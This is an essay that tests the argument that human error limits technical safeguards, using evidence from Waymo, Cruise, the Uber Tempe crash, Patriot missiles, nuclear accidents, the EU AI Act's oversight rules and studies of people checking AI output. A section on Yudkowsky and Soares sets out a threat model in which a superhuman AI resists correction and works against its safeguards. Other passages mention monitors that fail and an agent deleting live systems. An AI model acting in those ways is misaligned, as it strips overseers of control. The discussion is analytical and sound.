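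Even if the figure did measure causes, it would not measure how many crashes automation can prevent. Automated cars may make some of the same mistakes, and they will make new ones. The survey also counted only crashes, so it left out the times a driver prevented one. If automation prevented 80% of the crashes in the 94% and caused new ones equal to 10% of the old total, the net reduction would be 0.94 × 0.8 − 0.1, or about 65%.

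The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied more than 5,000 crashes to work out which errors self-driving cars would avoid. According to Claims Journal's *Institute Says Self-Driving Cars Could Prevent Only a Third of U.S. Crashes* (2020), a third of the crashes came solely from failures of perception or from an incapacitated driver, which better sensors and a computer that can't fall asleep should prevent. Many of the rest involved choices such as speeding. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) gives one-third as the likely reduction if automated cars drive too much like people, but companies could prevent more crashes by programming their cars never to speed.

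### Waymo's record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, has run taxis without drivers since 2020. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's own researchers, compared 56.7 million driverless miles to January 2025 with human driving on the same kinds of road in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). They also had significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or a single vehicle, and none of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common than with human drivers.

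The company evaluated its own safety, which could have biased the result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) repeated the comparison for IIHS. Companies must report even trivial bumps to the government, whereas people often don't report real crashes to the police, so the researchers read each company report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Collision Repair Mag gives the human figure as 900,509 in about 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 1.3 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.1.

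IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) breaks the result down by city. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, but that means very little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance in which an average human driver would have had about two crashes.

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did and were struck from behind 40% less often. The second finding is evidence against some people's suspicion that robotaxis brake so abruptly that other drivers run into them.

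The size of the benefit depends on the measure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint covering several companies, reports that about half of the driverless cars in reported crashes had nobody inside. Because an empty car has no occupants to injure, this explained about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash hurt someone. The remaining difference was still large. Empty cars cannot account for the reduction in crashes that IIHS found, because that figure does not depend on how many people were hurt.

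Waymo's own figures, which cover 271.3 million miles to June 2026, show 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than average drivers would have had, or about 3 instead of 58. Deaths alone are still too rare to compare, because human drivers would have had only about three in that distance at the American average of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles. IIHS's comparison left out motorways, which Waymo did not use at the time, and analysts cited in Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped.

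By IIHS's count, the total number of crashes fell by about two-thirds with Waymo's cars, even though Waymo's designers make mistakes. In late 2025 the Austin school district caught the cars repeatedly driving past stopped school buses, and it recorded more cases after Waymo updated the software. The drop in crashes is strong evidence that automation does not just move error to the designers and leave the total unchanged.

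### Cruise and its regulators

General Motors' subsidiary Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and then stopped. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car then pulled over, as its designers had intended after a minor collision, and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) while she was trapped underneath.

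Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what happened next, and the firm found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials the following morning. The staff at the meetings planned to play the video and let it "speak for itself". Their internet connection was poor, so some officials may not have seen the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not find that the staff had set out to deceive the officials.

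California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to NHTSA, and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the next month.

Cruise issued a fix for the software fault to all 950 of its cars within weeks, but it could not easily restore the trust of officials who relied on it for information. IIHS identified 50 Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but outsiders cannot properly compare Cruise's driving with Waymo's because Cruise had not published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

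### Which of these conditions does AI meet?

Airlines had five advantages, some of which hospitals and Waymo shared. Airlines had frequent small failures to learn from, and no single failure could do unlimited harm. People could report mistakes without punishment, outsiders investigated the serious ones, and the technology changed slowly enough for the lessons to remain useful. Nobody has shown that all five are necessary. Waymo, for example, updates its software often, and companies that report crashes to NHTSA get no immunity. The list also comes from looking at successes, the opposite of the bias Perrow complained about, which was studying only the plants that exploded.

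AI development meets the first condition best. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so developers soon hear about common faults, but they hear much less about rare ones or mistakes that users never notice.

Whether it meets the second depends on the use. A bad summary or a faulty program usually does limited damage, and someone can correct it. The largest air disaster kills several hundred people, and airlines keep flying and learn from it. People who fear an irreversible AI disaster worry about a failure with no such limit, and a good record on small failures cannot rule it out.

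In AI, incident reporting and outside auditing are both new, and companies still do much of the investigating themselves. Engineers who disclose a mistake have no scheme as well established as NASA's to protect them.

AI fails the fifth condition most clearly. Boeing has built versions of the 737 since the 1960s, so a lesson from one decade usually applies in the next, but AI companies replace their best models within months. A thousand trials of one model without a failure give less assurance about its successor, which may do things the old one could not.

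Optimists reasonably reply that near misses can make up for the lack of survivable disasters. United's pilots learned of the danger near Washington from a near miss, and TWA's could have learned from the same event. Near misses are also far more common than accidents, so counting them shows sooner whether a safeguard works. Suppose a system has one disaster every ten years and 300 near misses for each disaster, or 30 a year. If a new safeguard halves both, the fall from 30 near misses a year to 15 will probably be visible within a year or two, while the same change in disasters would take many decades to see. AI developers can also deliberately provoke near misses by testing a model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it away from outside systems.

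The reply depends on near misses having the same causes as the disaster, on the failure developing slowly enough to produce some, and on somebody acting on them. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and PSA Airlines flight 5342 collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then reviewed records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions near the airport on which a helicopter and an airliner had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. The FAA already had this data but had not moved the helicopter route.

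## The argument applied to AI, from 2016

Writers on military technology were among the first to apply Perrow's theory to AI. Paul Scharre works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he asked whether armed forces could control weapons that would choose and attack targets on their own. He left aside whether such weapons would be legal or ethical.

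Scharre measured the danger by "damage potential", the harm a system could do after it starts to fail and before a person can correct it. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for approval before each attack, so a failure may cause a single wrong attack. A supervised weapon keeps attacking until someone stops it. If it fires every five seconds and its operator needs a minute to notice the failure, it can make twelve wrong attacks. A fully autonomous weapon may keep attacking until it runs out of ammunition, and every copy of it may have the same fault.

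His main evidence came from the Patriot, an American air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 24 March its computer mistook a British Tornado for a missile. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly failed, and the operator accepted the computer's classification, a case of automation bias. A Pentagon task force noted that this equipment had already performed poorly in many exercises, and was puzzled that the problem "never garners enough resolve" to fix it. The Army then put its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April a false missile track appeared, and an operator brought a battery to "ready" in response. The battery was still in automatic mode, so it fired, killing a US Navy pilot.

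Patriots fired at only 11 targets in that war, and two of them (18%) were friendly aircraft. But 60 batteries operated alongside 41,000 allied flights, and the task force estimated millions of possible encounters with friendly aircraft. If there were two million encounters, the system failed about once per million. Scharre concluded, as Perrow had, that even a very rare failure becomes practically certain with enough use.

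He therefore wanted to keep a person in the process as a fail-safe. The United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) was less confident. Its *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) suggested that human-machine teams alone would not be enough to prevent unintended harm. The Patriot cases support both views. An operator approved the attack on the Tornado, but the crews could stop firing once they saw the mistake.

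### From weapons to AI in general

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar then at the University of Copenhagen, extended the theory to civilian AI in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018). He argued that many AI systems are faster than a reactor and harder to understand. Perrow had warned that safeguards add complexity, and Maas applied this warning to programs that monitor an AI system or shut it down, since these can fail unnoticed or react in unexpected ways. He also argued that it may be hard to learn from near misses, because people who don't understand how a system reaches its decisions may not recognise a near miss when it happens.

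Maas allowed for exceptions. A program that recommends prison sentences can be badly biased, but courts act on its advice slowly enough for someone to check it. In healthcare and transport, everyone involved has some interest in safety and a reason to share lessons. He thought the danger was greatest where rivals compete at speed, as in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, trading programs helped push the Dow Jones share index down by nearly 10% within minutes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading after a steep fall, but Scharre pointed out that nobody can call such a halt in a war.

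The evidence for Maas's view was uneven. The Patriots and the trading programs mostly followed rules that people had written, so they are much better evidence for the danger of speed than for the danger of opaque neural networks.

Other writers added to this account in different ways:

- Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, looked at rivalry between states. Danzig (2018), in *Technology roulette*, warned that the pursuit of military superiority could increase the dangers it was meant to reduce, partly because new technologies spread to countries with looser safety standards. One country's excellent procedures do not protect it from another's accident.
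- Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, combined Perrow's theory with high-reliability research and with the study of how organisations depend on their surroundings. They wanted analysts to look for risky properties of a system instead of a single root cause, and they added risks specific to AI, such as those of growing intelligence.
- In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, gave organisational failure a chapter of its own in an overview of catastrophic AI risks. One of its examples was a slip at OpenAI. While tidying code, researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward that trained a language model, and overnight the model learned to write the sexually explicit text that it should have avoided. The overview also warned that work presented as safety research can make a model more capable, and so more dangerous.
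- *Machine Failing* (2024) objected that both accident theories are too narrow for military software, and drew attention to flaws in how armed forces buy and develop it.

### The case against fixing one component at a time

Kroll and colleagues set out the organisational argument at length in July 2026. They define an AI system as everything that goes into putting a model to use, including the data, the model, the monitoring software, and the people who set the system's goals, buy it, review it and decide when to release it. They argue that safety is a property of the whole system, because parts that each work as specified can still cause harm together.

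Most technical work on AI safety concerns the model, which is only one part of a larger system. Developers train the model to behave well, test it on benchmarks, attack it to find weaknesses ("red teaming") and filter its output. Kroll and colleagues accept that this work is useful, but they question how much a security test helps if a company's leaders routinely release products that fail it. Improving one part also doesn't always make the whole system safer. A more accurate face-recognition program makes fewer mistakes, but it can also make abusive surveillance more effective.

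They describe six "unlearned lessons" from earlier disasters. One is that organisations underestimate risk even when they are looking for it. For example, an American healthcare program chose patients for extra care by using the cost of their treatment as a measure of how ill they were. Less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated what Black patients needed. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure had introduced it.

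Another lesson, which they call "kick the can", is that designers leave hard decisions to operators and then blame them. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona failed to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle across the road and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. She had been looking at her phone and was partly to blame, but Lisanne Bainbridge had explained 35 years earlier why people are bad at monitoring a machine when they seldom have to intervene. Kroll and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

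The remedies Kroll and colleagues propose are also organisational. A company can appoint critics to look for ways a product might fail, but a critic without independence, information or influence provides only the appearance of scrutiny. They find a better model in site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large websites running. Managers agree in advance how much downtime a service may have. An uptime target of 99.9%, for example, allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. When a service has used up its allowance, engineers can delay new features until it is stable again. Leaders can overrule the engineers, but then have to account for the decision. The arrangement works partly because downtime hurts the company. Where safety would cost a company money without a comparable return, they expect regulators will have to impose the commitment.

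They also answer Perrow's complaint that safeguards add complexity. Following Leveson, they hold that a new control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. The best option is a redesign that removes the hazard, because it reduces both risk and complexity.

Kroll and colleagues are more convincing about what goes wrong than about how to fix it. They acknowledge that hardly anyone has studied whether the documentation and governance practices now common in AI reduce harm. Their claim that people can reduce risk but never "solve" it follows largely from their definition of safety as a claim about every foreseeable state of a system. No record can prove such a claim about any system, whether a footbridge or a chatbot, though events can refute it.

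### Testing the argument step by step

Kroll and colleagues do not conclude that technical safeguards are futile. Someone who does could argue as follows:

1. People specify, install and maintain every safeguard, and people can override it.
2. Those people err, and shared pressures make their errors coincide.
3. Society cannot allow some AI failures to happen even once.
4. Technical safeguards therefore cannot make the risk acceptable.

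People specify and install every safeguard. Even if a program writes a filter, someone decides to use it. But people cannot override every safeguard at the moment it matters, as the containment building at Three Mile Island showed. The premise that they can is much closer to true for monitors, permissions and filters, which an engineer can change in seconds.

How far people's errors coincide varies, and it matters more than the fact that people err. In Swain and Guttmann's calibration example, a shared cause made a triple failure a thousand times more likely than it would have been if the mistakes were independent. In such a case, adding another safeguard with the same weakness barely reduces the chance of a joint failure, whereas making the shared cause ten times rarer makes the joint failure about ten times rarer.

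The Fukushima disaster of 2011 followed this pattern. An earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and its backup generators started. Then waves more than 40 feet high came over 30-foot walls and, according to Scharre, disabled 12 of the 13 generators. If each generator had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing, the chance of losing at least 12 would have been about one in 85 billion. Moving some of them to higher ground would have helped far more than adding another beside the rest. Common causes are therefore a good reason to make safeguards different from one another, as Maas also recommended for AI systems, but not to give up on safeguards.

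People disagree most about whether AI could cause a failure that nobody can undo. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) define existential risks as threats from which humanity could never recover its full potential. They argue that such risks call for prevention, whereas Kroll and colleagues reject talk of such hypothetical disasters. Grey and Segerie cite the more than 1,000 incidents in the AI Incident Database, but these cannot settle the matter because they were all lesser failures. In any case, the premise applies only to some uses of AI, since a shop, for example, can survive a bad answer from its chatbot.

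The phrase "cannot allow" is also ambiguous. If it means that the failure must be impossible, no policy passes the test, not even a worldwide ban, because the people negotiating the ban, inspecting laboratories and enforcing the rules would make mistakes. If it means that the failure must be extremely unlikely, the argument must specify an acceptable probability. Suppose society would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster over 10,000 dangerous occasions. Each occasion could then carry a risk of at most about 1 in 10 million. By the 3/n rule, showing this by trial alone would take about 30 million trials without a failure. All of them would have to be on the same model, which its makers will soon replace.

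So the premises support the conclusion that a clean testing record cannot show the risk to be low enough, but they do not establish the stronger claim that technical safeguards leave the risk too high. Anyone who wants to go ahead needs some other evidence, such as an understanding of why the failure cannot happen. This raises the same dispute over the burden of proof that *Challenger*'s engineers lost, in this case over whether developers must supply that evidence or their critics must prove the danger.

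### What follows from calling a failure human

An essay on AIhub, a website about AI research, argues that people are behind every decision a machine seems to make. If an AI agent deletes a company's live systems, people defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use.

This is correct, but it is equally true of a collapsed bridge, a successful vaccine and a Waymo taxi, all of which people made. The description "ultimately human" therefore doesn't distinguish dangerous artefacts from safe ones or show how large the risk is. It is more useful for deciding who should answer for a failure, which is the essay's concern. A company that blames "autonomous behaviour" leaves out the people who chose the permissions.

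Defenders of the argument should make the weaker claim that human error limits some safeguards more than others. An AI safeguard that relies on someone reading thousands of alerts a day is more like a surgical checklist than the pins on a gas cylinder, and the pessimists have good reason to doubt it.

Knowing the cause of a failure also does not identify the remedy. Early in the twentieth century, factory owners and machine designers blamed workers' carelessness for their injuries. Kroll and colleagues quote a principle from 1915 that took a different approach: where safety depends on something the operator must do, the machine should be designed so that it cannot run until the operator has done it. Machines designed this way injured fewer workers, even though the workers were no more careful than before.

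The healthcare program had a similar remedy. Its developers meant well, but they made a poor choice about what it should predict. Ziad Obermeyer and his colleagues, who exposed the problem in 2019, worked with the manufacturer to train the program on a measure that combined health with cost. This reduced the bias they had measured by 84% without requiring the developers to become wiser in general.

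Technical problems can also need institutional remedies. The Patriot's faulty identification equipment was a technical problem that engineers could presumably have fixed, but the Army needed somebody with the authority and the money to insist on it. The pessimists' best reply is therefore that a technical remedy for human error may exist, but an organisation still has to notice the problem, choose the remedy and keep it in place.

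### If nobody knows what the safeguard should be

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think this argument concentrates on the lesser problem. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that no one knows how to ensure that an AI system far more intelligent than people would pursue the goals its makers intend. Developers build a modern model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well in training, not by writing its behaviour line by line. They cannot tell from those numbers what the model would do if it were much more capable. An institution could therefore follow its procedures perfectly and still fail, because nobody knows what the procedures should be.

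Yudkowsky and Soares use three fields of engineering to explain why they expect the first attempt to go wrong:

- Engineers can test a space probe on the ground, but they cannot fetch it back after launch, when conditions differ from those of the test. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units where another's expected metric ones. An AI system powerful enough to resist correction would similarly be out of reach, and its makers could have tested only weaker systems.
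- A reactor can run away faster than people can react. More than 99% of the neutrons from splitting uranium appear almost instantly, and the rest come seconds later. Operators can control the reaction only while it depends on the late ones. At Chernobyl it passed that narrow margin. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that an AI system which improves itself could also escalate too quickly, and they point out that reactor designers at least knew the physics.
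- In computer security, an attacker searches for the one input that the designers overlooked. A flaw that chance would almost never trigger can then cause a failure every time. An AI system working against its safeguards would search in the same way, so failure rates from ordinary use would say little about how well the safeguards would hold.

The analogies explain why the problem could be hard, but they do not show that it is unsolvable. Engineers have sent many probes to other planets and have repaired some of them by radio. Those who expect gradual progress reply that developers can find and correct dangerous behaviour in each model before building a stronger one. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the first model able to defeat its makers will differ from all earlier ones in that crucial ability. The dispute depends on how well tests of weaker systems predict the behaviour of stronger ones,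 and on whether a stronger system would act as an adversary.

Their argument is independent of the one about human error. If they are right, better institutions can at most allow more time to solve the technical problem. If someone does solve it, an organisation will still have to apply the solution without making a mistake like NASA's.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Both arguments draw on nuclear history, as do many proposals for governing AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from that history and lists the differences critics see between nuclear weapons and AI. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect. Private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably.

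Some of these differences specifically weaken the comparison between safeguards. A permissive action link protects a physical object that an army can count and guard, but a thief can copy a model's files and leave the original in place. Reactor analysts could also look up how often pumps and valves had failed. Nobody has a comparable record for the parts of a neural network, so a calculation like the *Reactor Safety Study*'s would be based on even less evidence.

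Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without being close. It can supply concepts, warn of policies that failed and make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. That seems right, and the nuclear record is also useful for the argument about human error, because its evidence about people is more relevant to AI than its evidence about devices. Officers fell asleep on duty and managers ignored a warning, and neither failure is specific to nuclear work.

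### Abandon, reform or redesign

Perrow argued that when systems are too complex and tightly coupled to be safe, people must "live and die with their risks, shut them down, or radically redesign them" (quoted in Scharre). People who apply his argument to AI mostly recommend shutting it down or slowing it, redesigning it, or improving the organisations that run it, an approach Perrow trusted less.

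Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. A halt would depend on fallible inspectors, but their mistakes might be easier to correct. If building a forbidden system takes months, inspectors who miss it at first may find it later. Politics is the larger obstacle. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activity, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. According to one of the studies Hatz reviews, Moscow saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. A halt that preserved one country's lead in AI would probably meet the same objection.

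Others would strengthen the institutions. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) argues that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI system must together work as a high-reliability organisation. Evidence from aircraft carriers suggests that this approach would suit a hospital or an electricity grid better than the development of new models, because each new model is partly unfamiliar. Reforming an institution also takes years, and competition can undo the reforms.

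Engineering for error means assuming that people will make mistakes and limiting the damage. Maas suggested reducing a system's speed or autonomy outside the conditions it was built for. A slower system gives people more time to intervene, but its owner loses some performance. Safeguards may also encourage haste. Hatz describes a model of technology races in which spending on safety can increase the danger, because developers respond by releasing less mature systems sooner. By the same reasoning, a safer test environment would make any given experiment less risky but lead a company to run more dangerous ones.

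## Human oversight of AI, in law and in experiments

Scharre wanted to keep a person in the process as a fail-safe when weapons choose their own targets. The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to civilian AI. Article 14 requires every system that the Act classes as high-risk to have human oversight, meaning that a person can monitor, correct or stop it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists some of the fields this category covers, including biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The category also includes AI built into certain products that EU safety law already regulates.

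### What Article 14 requires

The Act divides the work between providers, which develop a system, and deployers, which use it. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text in five paragraphs:

1. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use.
2. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.
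3. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.
4. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and notice when it behaves oddly, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.
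5. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers this disproportionate.

Paragraph 4 describes what overseers must be able to do, but the article doesn't specify how many errors they must catch. For automation bias, providers only have to help overseers stay aware of it. When Skitka explained the bias to students in advance, they followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many unannounced events. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether awareness is enough and point out that the Act divides responsibility for the problem unevenly between providers and deployers. Deployers set the workload and deadlines, which providers can do little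 about.

The word "separately" in paragraph 5 matters because two officers who look at the same match on the same screen, one after the other, are highly dependent in Swain and Guttmann's sense, and the second check may add little.

High-risk systems do not have to meet these requirements yet. Standalone systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. It moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish detailed standards. Regulators will presume that providers who follow these standards comply with the Act.

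### Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks that rules like these rest on abilities people do not have. Green (2021), *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviews 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents from around the world. The weakest restrict only decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an office can comply by having someone approve the output without reading it. Others require that officials keep the discretion to overrule the algorithm. Seven call for "meaningful" oversight, but none defines it precisely.

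Green argued that discretion does not help much because people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London judged matches from a live facial-recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overruled algorithms that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant, they often did so to detain people the algorithm would have released. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations of an algorithm's reasoning sometimes made people trust its mistakes more.

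Green's second objection is that a human check makes a bad system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence under appeal because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argued that there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any decision, and that if the score does change decisions, the court should have examined its accuracy.

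Human oversight also lets an agency take credit for an algorithm's successes and blame its staff for the failures. In Detroit, for example, police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match. The police chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, but blamed sloppy investigation and disciplined the officers.

Green did not want governments to remove the overseers or to give up algorithms altogether. He proposed "institutional oversight", which would work like this:

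1. An agency considers whether the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban police facial recognition, however accurate it became.
2. It asks how far the decision needs individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. If the decision needs little judgement and the algorithm is reliable, the algorithm can do most of the work.
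3. For anything in between, the agency tests people and the algorithm together, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would use it. It adopts the algorithm only if decisions improve, and keeps monitoring them afterwards.
4. The agency publishes its case, and the public or an elected body must approve it before use begins. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a procedure like this for surveillance technology.

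Some of Green's evidence is open to interpretation. A judge who detains someone against the algorithm's advice may be biased, or may be weighing something the algorithm leaves out. Green also cites one clear exception, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His alternative still depends on fallible people, since a city council can approve a bad system, but a council has weeks to decide and can call experts, while a caseworker may have minutes. Green's strongest point is that before agencies rely on human overseers, they should have to show that those overseers catch errors, as they would with any other safeguard.

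### The crash in Tempe

Uber's fatal test-car crash in Arizona shows what can happen when a company relies on an overseer without checking that they can do the job. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, the test car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at 45 mph along a lit road in Tempe when Elaine Herzberg began pushing a bicycle across it, away from any crosswalk.

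- The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. The software kept changing its mind about what she was and never predicted her path. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that its design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".
- It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could only soften a crash, and relied on the driver to act instead.
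- The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Hard braking in the last 1.2 seconds could not have prevented the collision. But if the brakes had acted at once and slowed the car by 7 metres per second every second, it would have hit her at less than 20 mph.

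Uber had removed two other safeguards. It had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, which it said were incompatible with its system at the time. Five months before the crash, it had cut the test drivers in each car from two to one. Streetsblog USA reports that investigators found no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff in the team that ran the tests.

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, and thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It called long lapses of attention a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber had not properly recognised this risk or supervised its drivers effectively, which the NTSB attributed to a poor safety culture. Other contributing factors it listed included Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, while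 impaired by drugs.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Kroll and colleagues took the term "moral crumple zone" from Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher at the Data & Society institute, who had introduced it with this crash as her opening example. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blaming the nearest person protects the technology. Her main historical example is the Three Mile Island accident. Two weeks after it, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. An Associated Press report on the official findings mentioned the badly designed control room only at the end.

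Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, but she objects that the coverage left out the people who had designed the control room, postponed repairs and neglected to regulate. Tempe fits her idea only partly, because she is describing people with little control over the machine, and Vasquez could probably have stopped the car. Still, replacing Vasquez with a more careful driver would have left every other weakness in place. After the crash, Uber took two measures that do not depend on the driver watching the road. It made the Volvo's warning and braking systems available again, and it revised its own software. Uber told investigators that the revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact.

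### How well people check AI output

Most of the experiments Green cites predate today's AI systems. In a 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 more recent experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower the result when the AI was better. This complicates the case for human oversight, since organisations often buy an AI system because it outperforms their staff.

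Bad AI advice can still mislead people who have been trained to evaluate it. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course in using AI that covered how to evaluate its answers critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group averaged 73% and the others averaged 85%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval, 7 to 21). Both groups received AI advice, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice.

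Explanations do not reliably help either, although Article 14 mentions tools for interpreting a system's output. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes an experiment in which physicians received AI advice with one of two kinds of explanation. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy was 23.6% with one kind and 26.1% with the other. One kind, "local" explanations, led physicians to trust the AI more quickly, whether or not it was right.

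People can also trust a machine too little. In a Swedish trial of breast screening that covered nearly 55,000 women, having AI software replace one of the two radiologists who normally read each scan led to the detection of 4% more cancers. Yet Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports that radiologists in the trial were up to three times more likely to trust another person's opinion than the software's. The researchers thought that this could reduce the benefit of using AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*

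Trust also changes with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans in one hospital system as it introduced software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lung. At first, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the software flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have checked less carefully, and the rejection rate alone does not show which. Over the same period, the number of scans that each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. Some radiologists rejected half of the flags while others accepted almost all of them, so how much checking a patient's scan received depended partly on who read it.

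### The radiologists who were usually right

The best evidence in favour of overseers comes from Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York, where researchers studied 32,501 scans for the same kind of clot. RT reports that the radiologists and the software disagreed on about 2% of the scans. Specialists reviewed these disagreements and sided with the radiologist in 88.7% of them. The radiologists found 483 clots that the software had missed, 15% of the total.

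The published percentages imply that in about three-quarters of the disagreements, the software had flagged nothing and the radiologist had found a clot by reading the scan. Radiologists rejected a flag on only about 170 scans. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that the specialists backed 85.6% of these rejections, so about 25 patients had a clot that the software had found and the radiologist had dismissed. News reports can wrongly suggest that the disagreements were all cases of radiologists overruling the software, and that the radiologists were nearly always right to do so.

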